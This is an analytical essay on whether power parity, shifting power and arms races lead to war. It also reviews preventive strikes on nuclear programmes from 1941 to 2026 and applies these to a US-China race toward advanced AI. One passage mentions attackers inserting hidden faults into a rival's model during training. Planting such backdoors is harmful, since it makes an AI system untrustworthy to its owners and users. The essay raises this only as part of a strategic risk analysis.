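Equal pairs of states went to war only when one state was overtaking the other, and half of those overtaking pairs did. This matters for narrow gaps that are changing, where the parity claim predicts restraint and the shift claim predicts danger. But there are very few cases. If five of the 16 equal pairs had gone to war at random, all five would have been overtaking pairs about 6% of the time. The cases were also not independent, since each world war involved several pairs at once.

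In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) reject the theory's starting point. They find that Europe and the wider world have almost never had a dominant state that could arrange the international order to suit itself for long, and that power transitions are very rare and have usually been peaceful. In Lebow's data on wars since 1648, from *The Past and Future of War*, rising and dominant powers fought over their standing far more often than over security or material gain. Motives are hard to classify, though, because a government that fears being overtaken may be worried about both its standing and its security.

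### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The political scientist Graham Allison made a similar idea famous in *Destined for War* (2017). He calls it Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

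Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, the true rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. But Allison chose which rivalries to include, and wars make rivalries easier to notice. Some of his choices are debatable. He counts Japan's challenge to the United States before 1941, although Japan's economy was only a fraction of the size of America's. He also counts Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s, which raised little fear of war.

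The count also lacks a comparison group. European great powers fought one another often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, whether or not one of them was rising. If three quarters of rivalries with a steady balance also led to war, a rate of 75% would not show that transitions make war more likely. Lebow and Valentino wrote eight years before Allison's book, but their finding that transitions rarely happen and seldom cause wars raises the same doubt about his argument.

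Four of Allison's cases were peaceful, including both that began after 1945. The other two are Spain's rise against Portugal in the late fifteenth century and America's against Britain.

### Comparing every pair of states

Other researchers get far more cases by comparing every pair of states in every year. Most of them measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. If two states score A and B, the first state's capability ratio is

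A / (A + B)

A state with 12% of the world's capability that faces a state with 8% therefore has a ratio of 0.6.

Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, studied all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Most of the factors he tested, including rough equality of power, were associated with war as expected when he considered each separately. When he considered them together, whether the states were neighbours mattered most. The absence of overwhelming superiority came fifth out of six, also behind the lack of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. Buhaug (2005), in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, reran the analysis with newer data and other statistical models and got similar results, except on democracy.

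Bremer's result shows that very unequal states seldom fight, perhaps because the weaker one gives in or because the two have little to fight about. It is weaker evidence for the danger of parity than it may appear, because it doesn't show that a state is safer with a rival half its size than with one of equal size.

In *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017), Gibler argues that the link between parity and conflict is a by-product of how states form. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when Spain's American colonies became independent in the early nineteenth century. Neighbours that form together often have similar resources, and they may also have unsettled borders. When they fight over those borders, parity appears to be the cause because it is common among them. Gibler studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another,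 from 1816 to 2001. Once he accounted for the conditions in which states formed, the link between parity and disputes disappeared. He found no link between parity and war at all.

Gibler also finds that differences in capability between states hardly change over time. Most studies of parity therefore compare pairs of states that have long been equal with pairs that have long been unequal, and provide little evidence about what happens when a wide gap narrows.

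A wide lead may not make the leading state safer either. *Gravitating toward War* finds that unequal pairs of states fight less but that powerful states fight more. A state that increases its lead makes the pair more unequal and becomes more powerful, so the first change would lower its risk of war and the second would raise it.

### Uncertainty near parity

Parity might still matter because it makes the result of a war harder to predict. *Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) models a challenger that makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how much the defender would give up to avoid war. If the challenger demands too much, the two sides fight. Reed's theory and data suggest that this uncertainty is greatest near parity, which makes conflict more likely there.

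Suppose that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined capabilities, and that its rival is 20% stronger than it thinks. If the state believes the two are equal, it puts its chance at 50% when the true figure is about 45%. If it believes it is ten times stronger, it puts its chance at 91% when the true figure is 89%. The same mistake about the rival's strength causes an error in the estimated chance of winning that is almost three times as large at parity.

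Reed could not observe what the challengers in his data knew, so he inferred their uncertainty from the balance of power. If he is right, better information should reduce the danger of parity. In some of the racing models, by contrast, two developers cut back on safety when they discover they are level.

### How poorly the standard index measures strength

These findings depend on how well researchers can measure power. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio, the standard measure, predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than guessing. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted outcomes roughly ten times better. Much of the ratio's weakness therefore came from how it combined the data. The new measure is still limited to what the old data recorded, and they trained it on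 disputes that happened, which may differ from those that leaders avoided.

A poor measure usually makes a real effect look smaller, so Gibler's failure to find a link between parity and war is less conclusive than it would be with a good measure. A poor measure can also lead researchers to the wrong answer. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their own measure, they found, contrary to the original conclusion, that conflict was most likely when the stronger state had the smaller share of the benefits.

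That finding suggests why shifts in power could matter more than parity. If a state's power and its share of the benefits have both been stable for decades, the share has probably had time to adjust to the power. When a state grows quickly, its power can exceed its share. The danger then comes from this mismatch, which can arise before the two states are equal in power or long after.

### Expected shifts

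Testing the preventive motive directly requires knowing what leaders expected. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' power and used it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war. When a state's estimated chance rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts.

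This is probably the best statistical evidence for the shift claim, but it uses a forecast that leaders never saw in place of their own expectations. A state might secretly expect a new weapon that no model could predict, or its rival might panic over growth that the model rates as ordinary. The result is also clearer about the direction of the effect than about how large a shift has to be to cause a war.

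In the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), an extreme but unlikely power shift is more dangerous than a moderate, likely one. This result is still only theoretical. The paper's evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a different prediction, that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debts.

### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

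In the summer of 1914 the tsar approved the Great Programme, a plan to enlarge Russia's peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. France was also lending Russia money for railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. Germany's plan for a war on two fronts was to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still mobilising, and then send its armies east. Faster Russian mobilisation would leave Germany less time to defeat France.

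That spring, as the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. In July Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg said that the future belonged to Russia, according to an aide's diary. Historians dispute whether the aide rewrote those entries after the war.

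These fears fit what Levy calls the logic of "better now than later", in which the specific quarrel is secondary to the balance of power. The quarrel in 1914 was over Serbia, where Germany had few interests of its own. But historians disagree about how far fear of Russia explains what Germany did:

- Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and used the crisis to try to do so.
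- Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues that they deliberately brought about a major war because they expected Russia to overtake Germany.
- Konrad Jarausch thinks Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk. He hoped that Austria-Hungary would defeat Serbia quickly while Russia stood aside, but he was prepared to fight if it did not.
- Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility across several capitals, including St Petersburg and Paris.

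An enforceable limit on the Russian army might have kept the peace if Copeland is right, but it would only have made German expansion easier if Fischer is. In Jarausch's version, fear of the power shift made German leaders more willing to risk war in a crisis they might otherwise have tried to calm. That seems the most plausible way for a power shift to contribute to a war, and it fits Levy's finding that the preventive motive has never been a sufficient cause.

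Because war broke out, no one could find out whether Moltke's forecast was right. Germany had beaten Russia by early 1918, but Russia had never completed the Great Programme.

Organski and Kugler also used the First World War as evidence for power transition theory, but they saw Germany as the rising power that had caught up with Britain. Allison classifies Germany the same way. Germany was rising relative to Britain but feared decline relative to Russia, so the war can support either theory, depending on which pair of countries a researcher chooses.

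### Arms races

Two rivals can arm quickly without changing the balance between them, so an arms race is different from both parity and a power shift. If each side doubles its forces, their capability ratio stays the same. According to an old argument for deterrence, the build-up should make war less likely by making it more destructive. The opposing argument is that the build-up increases mistrust and strengthens the politicians and officers who want to fight.

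Michael Wallace found in 1979 that arms races almost always ended in war, but other researchers could not reproduce his result. Miller (2025) sets out the counts from Wallace and two later studies, by Paul Diehl and Susan Sample, and adds his own:

| Study | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
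| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Most of Wallace's evidence for a link between arms races and war came from the two world wars, which he split into many separate pairs. His measure of an arms race may also have included build-ups by only one side. The difference Diehl found is small enough to be due to chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried several measures and sets of disputes and found a link between arming and war every time, even without the disputed pairs from the world wars. Many of the arms races that had seemed to end peacefully involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. Miller's count covers clashes between long-term rivals, and he calls his measure of build-ups provisional.

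In the last two rows, disputes were about three times as likely to become wars if there was an arms race, but roughly three quarters of the disputes with an arms race did not become wars. These studies also cover only disputes, so they leave out any arms race that deterred one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, corrected for this by identifying arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

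Hostility could still explain the whole pattern, because states that hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight. As a made-up example, suppose that arming has no effect, and that 40% of very hostile disputes become wars, compared with 5% of the rest. If 60% of disputes with an arms race are very hostile, but only 9% of other disputes are, then 26% of disputes with an arms race and 8% of the others would become wars, which are the same rates Sample found.

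Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, therefore called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues statistically modelled the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate processes and still found the link. That result makes hostility a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since no dataset records everything that makes two governments dislike each other. States may also arm because they already expect a war. Miller cites Ethiopia and Eritrea, which arguably began building up their forces in 1996, two years before they fought.

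Adding control variables can make a study's estimates less accurate. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, warns against controlling for a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. If fear of a rival's growth leads a state to arm, and arming leads to war, a researcher who compares only equally armed states may wrongly conclude that the fear had no effect.

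Sample (1998) suggests in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* that arming could itself contribute to war, because leaders who believe in power politics see a dispute differently, and choose different policies, when both sides are arming. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that military spending also deters conflict, but that even sharp increases have only a modest effect. Sample (2002) notes in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* that nearly all the earlier research on build-ups covered major powers, which makes it less useful for a general theory of war but more relevant to the United States and China.

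### Applying the record to AI

Very few past cases resemble a contest between two nuclear powers. Only the last 20 of the 150 years in Bremer's study came after 1945, and only two of Allison's 16 cases did. Fearon notes in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that major powers have been at peace with one another in the nuclear age. Nuclear weapons may have caused that peace. If so, studies of earlier wars overstate the danger today. A technology that made nuclear forces vulnerable would make the older record more relevant.

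The standard index is also a poor guide to AI, because it counts steel and soldiers but not chips or software. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, notes that the index gives raw materials too much weight, which is partly why it puts China above the United States, a ranking few observers would accept. By that measure, China has already overtaken the United States without a war. In AI models, the United States is still ahead by half a year or more. A theory that predicts war when one country overtakes another is hard to apply when measures differ on whether that has happened yet.

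An AI lead can also change faster, within months. The shift that Germany feared was due to take about three years, and the index has only one value a year. The theory suggests that faster shifts are more dangerous, but hardly any past shift was fast enough to test whether this holds at the speed of AI.

The risk of war may remain low even when a factor greatly increases it. If two states have a 0.2% chance of going to war in a normal year, a feared power shift that triples the risk raises it to 0.6%. Bell and Johnson's result is a good reason to pay attention to what Chinese and American leaders expect, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability of war from those expectations.

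## When states have attacked rivals' weapons programmes

The closest precedent for attacking a rival's AI project is attacking its nuclear programme. Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes many times since 1941 but have seldom done so outside wartime. The few that attacked in peacetime were far ahead of their targets.

### How often states have attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted consideration as serious if a leader or minister approved an attack, argued for one in private, or asked another country to help.

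*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if the two countries had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. The coefficient for past fighting was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, another team got the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it can't show whether the pattern would hold in new cases.

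Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred states, but individual cases suggest otherwise. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann writes that India decided against bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation, and that the United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. The effect may not appear in the data because they include attacks that states only considered, and a government that considered a strike may have rejected it because of the risk of retaliation.

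Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, most of them during wars. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iran bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980, and Iraq later bombed an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station. The United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, written in January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They left out American missile attacks on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998, presumably because they saw these as part of a continuing conflict.

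Many other planned attacks were never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States came close to bombing North Korea before a diplomatic deal ended the crisis for a time.

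### How much delay attacks cause

In a companion study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant and set back production by a few months. In 1991 some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States did not know they existed.

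The attacks that worked best came well before the target was close to a bomb. An attacker's legal case is also weakest at that stage, because the attacker faces no imminent threat. The timing of these attacks implies that a state worried about a narrowing gap would gain most from striking while its rival is still far behind. By the time the rival is close, it may have several sites and enough trained people to rebuild them.

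### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and American leaders expected to lose that monopoly. Some officials wanted to fight first. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. In 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, again raised the idea of deliberately provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger.

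American intelligence estimates were too inaccurate for leaders to time a preventive attack on the Soviet nuclear programme. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet nuclear test would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union carried it out the following month. A president who had relied on that estimate and planned to attack just before the first test would have been almost four years too late.

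Leaders also doubted that they could win quickly. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, a major 1950 policy paper, made a similar military argument and added that most Americans would find a surprise attack morally unacceptable. Around the end of 1954 Eisenhower approved a security policy that explicitly rejected preventive war.

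The United States had a wide nuclear lead over the Soviet Union and expected to lose much of it, but did not attack. Its nuclear monopoly did not protect its allies from the Soviet army.

### China, 1963 and 1964

China was a likely target by the three factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified. It was autocratic, it opposed American policy throughout Asia, and it had fought the United States in Korea. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would upset world politics intolerably. Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that he wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

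In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike. But they thought overt force was unrealistic, because China might retaliate and might break any promise it made under pressure. They also thought Soviet support might determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender.

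Kennedy therefore sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to sound out Khrushchev that July. Khrushchev replied that having nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September the son of Taiwan's leader proposed sending commandos to attack Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site so far inland without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

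In October 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned the need for action against China's nuclear programme. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, since China would remain far more vulnerable to American weapons than the United States would be to Chinese ones. According to the National Security Archive, a major State Department study that month concluded that the bomb's direct military value to China would be to deter an attack on its territory.

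In April 1964 Johnson compared four kinds of attack: American bombing, Taiwanese bombing, sabotage by agents inside China and a raid by Taiwanese commandos. He thought even a successful attack might delay China's programme by only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its facilities underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The main benefit would be to remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. Johnson preferred to keep the option in reserve in case China attacked a neighbour. His superior, Walt Rostow, sent the White House *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Rostow, 1964) and wrote in an attached note that it reflected a broad consensus among officials from several agencies.

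Johnson warned that the United States might not know about every important site. American intelligence had misunderstood the programme. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and thought a plant at Baotou contained the reactor to make it. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. The analysts believed that this plant was behind schedule, but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. Commandos could have destroyed the Baotou plant without stopping the test.

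Estimates of when China would test a bomb were no better. Burr and Richelson (2001) note in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that air force intelligence had suggested a test might come in late 1961. In August 1964 the CIA's analysts had satellite photographs of a test tower, but they thought China lacked the plutonium and did not expect a test until after the end of the year, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

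A month earlier, on 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers had decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They would still consider attacking if the two countries were already fighting, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. The president agreed, but the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest in joint action. Burr and Richelson think the president's wish to avoid a war with China mattered most, although he was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace.

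The United States did not attack, and the disaster Kennedy had feared did not follow. China did not become generally more aggressive, and the bomb may have hastened its reconciliation with the United States. But the concern about India was reasonable. India tested its own nuclear device in 1974, though a strike on China would at best have delayed one of India's reasons for doing so.

### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

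Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already at war with Iran and in no position to start a second war with Israel.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. Its defenders argue that without it, the United States might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991. But France had supplied Osiraq for civilian use, and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium secretly. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the attack led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination, and that Iraq was close to being able to build them when the Gulf War interrupted the programme. Both sides could be partly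 right. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium, and France refused further nuclear aid, but Iraq turned to a secret uranium programme that was harder to find.

The Syrian case is a clearer success. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the site and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt the reactor. Few governments criticised Israel.

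Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb al-Kibar. He thought the mission would be easy but refused. American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush also feared what he called "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Both countries knew about the reactor and faced a weak target, but only Israel, a neighbour that had fought several wars with Syria, considered the reactor dangerous enough to strike.

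### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran and because Iran's facilities were too dispersed for a few bombs to destroy its programme. The first reason weakened in 2024, when Israel and Iran attacked each other directly for the first time. Eisenstadt wrote in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) that by March 2025 many Israelis saw Iran's weakness as a unique opportunity to destroy its nuclear programme or at least set it back.

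Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, or even a few months, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and attacked an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

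Trump said the US strikes of June 2025 had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set the nuclear programme back by only a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. These estimates partly measure different things, since restarting a few centrifuges is much easier than rebuilding a whole programme. Inspectors could not confirm what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran might have moved before the bombing.

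On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump's announced aims now also included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government. These broader aims make the war a poor test of what a strike limited to nuclear sites can achieve, but it does show that a strike meant to delay a programme can be followed by a much larger war.

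### Whether narrow gaps invited attacks

The table compares the main cases outside major wars. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but other governments and experts widely believe it does.

| Possible attacker and target | Gap in nuclear weapons | How the target could retaliate | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Wide | Invade Western Europe | No |
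| United States and China, 1963–64 | Wide | Attack Taiwan or American bases | No |
| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Narrow: India had tested one device | Bomb Indian nuclear sites or fight a conventional war | No |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Wide | Shell Seoul | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Wide | Very little while fighting Iran | Yes |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Wide | Fire missiles at Israel | Yes |
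| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | Wide | Fire missiles at Israel and American bases | Yes |

In every peacetime attack, a state with nuclear weapons hit one that had none. The attackers wanted to stop a wide gap from narrowing. This fits the claim that expected shifts in power cause preventive attacks, and doesn't support the claim that narrow gaps invite strikes. But an expected shift was not enough by itself. The United States faced larger shifts from the Soviet Union and China and attacked neither, mainly because both could do much more harm in return than the states that were attacked.

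During wars, states have attacked the weapons programmes of rivals that were close to them in capability, or seemed to be. The Allies bombed the Norwegian heavy-water plant because they feared that Germany might build the bomb first, and learned only later that it was far behind. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war, when neither had nuclear weapons. A state already at war has less to fear from retaliation, so these attacks are weak evidence of what close rivals would do in peacetime.

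The peacetime evidence is also thin. Israel took part in every attack in the table, so its history of wars with its neighbours and its fear of destruction may explain the attacks better than the size of the gap does. The targets that were far behind were also the least able to retaliate, so the two effects are hard to separate. India and Pakistan are the only close rivals in the table. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, an attack becomes far more dangerous. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not do so.

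### How AI projects differ as targets

Israel could stop the Syrian programme by destroying one building. Advanced AI depends on many data centres, and Chinese companies rent some of theirs in other countries, so an attacker might have to bomb a state that has no part in the rivalry. But large data centres are easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, and harder to bury under a mountain because they need a lot of power and cooling. Advanced chip factories are rarer and may be better targets, but destroying one would not disable the chips already in use.

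Software is even harder to destroy. Iran may have saved its enriched uranium by moving it, but it could not copy it, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI model to another site in hours. Bombing the developer's data centres would slow the training of new models and reduce the number of copies it could run, but would not remove a capability it already had. If the model was open-weight, people around the world would also have copies.

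A short delay could still matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Robert Johnson thought delaying China's bomb by four or five years would achieve too little, because China would eventually build it anyway. The United States leads China in AI by only six or seven months, so stopping American development for half a year could erase most of that lead. A follower might therefore be more tempted to attack if it expected the leader to reach a decisive capability soon. The attack would close the gap only if the follower kept advancing in the meantime, which would be difficult if it depended on copying the leader.

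It is also less clear with AI than with nuclear weapons when an attack would be too late. American instruments detected China's first nuclear explosion immediately, and radioactive debris soon revealed that the bomb used uranium. No comparable event marks the point when AI becomes decisive. A rival government would know less about a project than its developer does, so it could easily attack a project that was years from a decisive capability, or wait until the developer had already copied the model elsewhere.

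## How likely an attack over advanced AI is

Researchers disagree widely about how likely the United States or China is to attack the other over AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND at the low end and the proponents of MAIM, who expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, at the high end. Part of the gap comes from what each side counts as an attack, because covert sabotage is much more likely than open war. The rest comes from disagreement about how much power AGI would bring and whether leaders would believe in that power soon enough to act.

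### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging how much incentive AGI would give a state to attack. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes its four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different kinds of attack would work, their downsides, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

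The expected shift is most dangerous if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that the first state to develop it will keep that advantage for a long time. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. China currently seems to be falling behind, but a lag of six or seven months in today's models probably does little to change the military balance, so its motive to attack depends on what its leaders expect from later models.

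The likelihood of an attack also depends on whether it could work. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. IAPS notes that computing power is still very centralised, which suggests that an attacker might need to hit far fewer targets. Attackers could also insert hidden faults into a model during training, or merely claim that they had. The owner might then trust the model too little to use it in weapons.

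The consequences depend on the kind of attack. China could launch cyberattacks, pay criminals to cut cables or even set off nuclear explosions, though IAPS thinks the more extreme options are far less likely. Even a limited strike could escalate, because the data centres that train AI also serve the economy and the armed forces, and the victim might see the strike as an attack on those.

The last variable covers both war and the demands a stronger rival might make without going to war. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would leave them alone after winning the race, they would have little reason to attack. But they have reason to doubt that it would, because the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as a challenge to its core interests. A war over Taiwan would make an attack on data centres much more likely, because the two countries would already be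 suffering most of the harm that fighting brings.

### Putting the variables together

Patell and Guest include a simple model in which a state loses c if it fights a preventive war and V if its rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it against the state. If the chance of the second outcome is p, the state fights only if pV is greater than c. The model assumes that a preventive war always succeeds. If an attack has only a probability s of stopping the rival, the condition becomes

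s × p × V > c

Patell and Guest also list three things an adversary may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Multiplying the chances of all three gives p.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary leaders. V is 100, and the loss from a nuclear war is also 100. Sabotage has a 20% chance of working and brings a loss of 2. Missile strikes have a 50% chance of working but carry a 30% risk of nuclear war, so their expected loss is 30.

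| | Cautious leader | Alarmed leader | Alarmed leader who expects the gap to stay narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive advantage is possible | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| The rival will get far enough ahead to have one | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| The rival would use it against the state | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of all three (p) | 6% | 58% | 7% |
| Benefit of sabotage, at a cost of 2 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
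| Benefit of missile strikes, at a cost of 30 | 3 | 29 | 3.6 |
| Best choice | Do nothing | Sabotage | Do nothing |

The numbers are invented, but they show how two governments with the same intelligence about a rival's models could reach opposite decisions. They also show why sabotage is the more likely form of attack, since missile strikes become the alarmed leader's best choice only if the risk of nuclear war is much lower than assumed here. At a 15% risk, for example, strikes would have a net gain of about 14, compared with 9.5 for sabotage.

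Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS article, thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Together, these estimates imply about a 42% chance of attacks that cause such a delay.

That figure is one researcher's judgment. It counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, so it is compatible with a low probability of war. In an article summarised by RAND, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues discuss preventive war as one of six ways that AI could lead to a major war. They consider all six unlikely, because leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further safeguards. These restraints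 are strongest against open war and would do less to stop a cyberattack that the attacker expected to be able to deny.

### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. Their 2025 working paper found that such a war is unlikely, but that states are more likely to fight one to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions but compares preventive attacks instead of preventive wars, so the ranking also covers strikes that do not lead to war.

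One argument for this ranking is that AGI could make an attack more effective and less dangerous for the attacker. A state that had it might be better at finding a rival's hidden facilities, breaking into its networks and defending against retaliation. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly. A state that loses a monopoly on AGI also returns to parity, which is a much smaller loss than coming under a rival's control.

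CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the competition into four phases. The reasons for and against an attack would differ in each.

| Phase | State with a motive to attack | Motive | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | The one falling behind | Prevent a monopoly | The rival may fail, or AGI may matter less than expected |
| One is on the cusp | The other | Use a last chance to prevent a monopoly | It may be too late, or a false alarm |
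| Only one has AGI | The owner | Preserve its monopoly | It may be able to get its way by threats |
| | The other | Weaken the owner before it can use AGI | The owner may be able to retaliate more effectively |
| Both have AGI | The one improving more slowly | Avoid falling behind again | A small gap may not matter |

A narrow gap would shorten the middle phases. If China reached AGI six months after the United States, Washington would have only those six months to decide whether to defend its monopoly. CNAS warns that the phases could also be hard to tell apart, because the arrival of AGI may be gradual and unseen. A government might then attack to prevent a monopoly its rival already had, or to preserve its own after it had ended.

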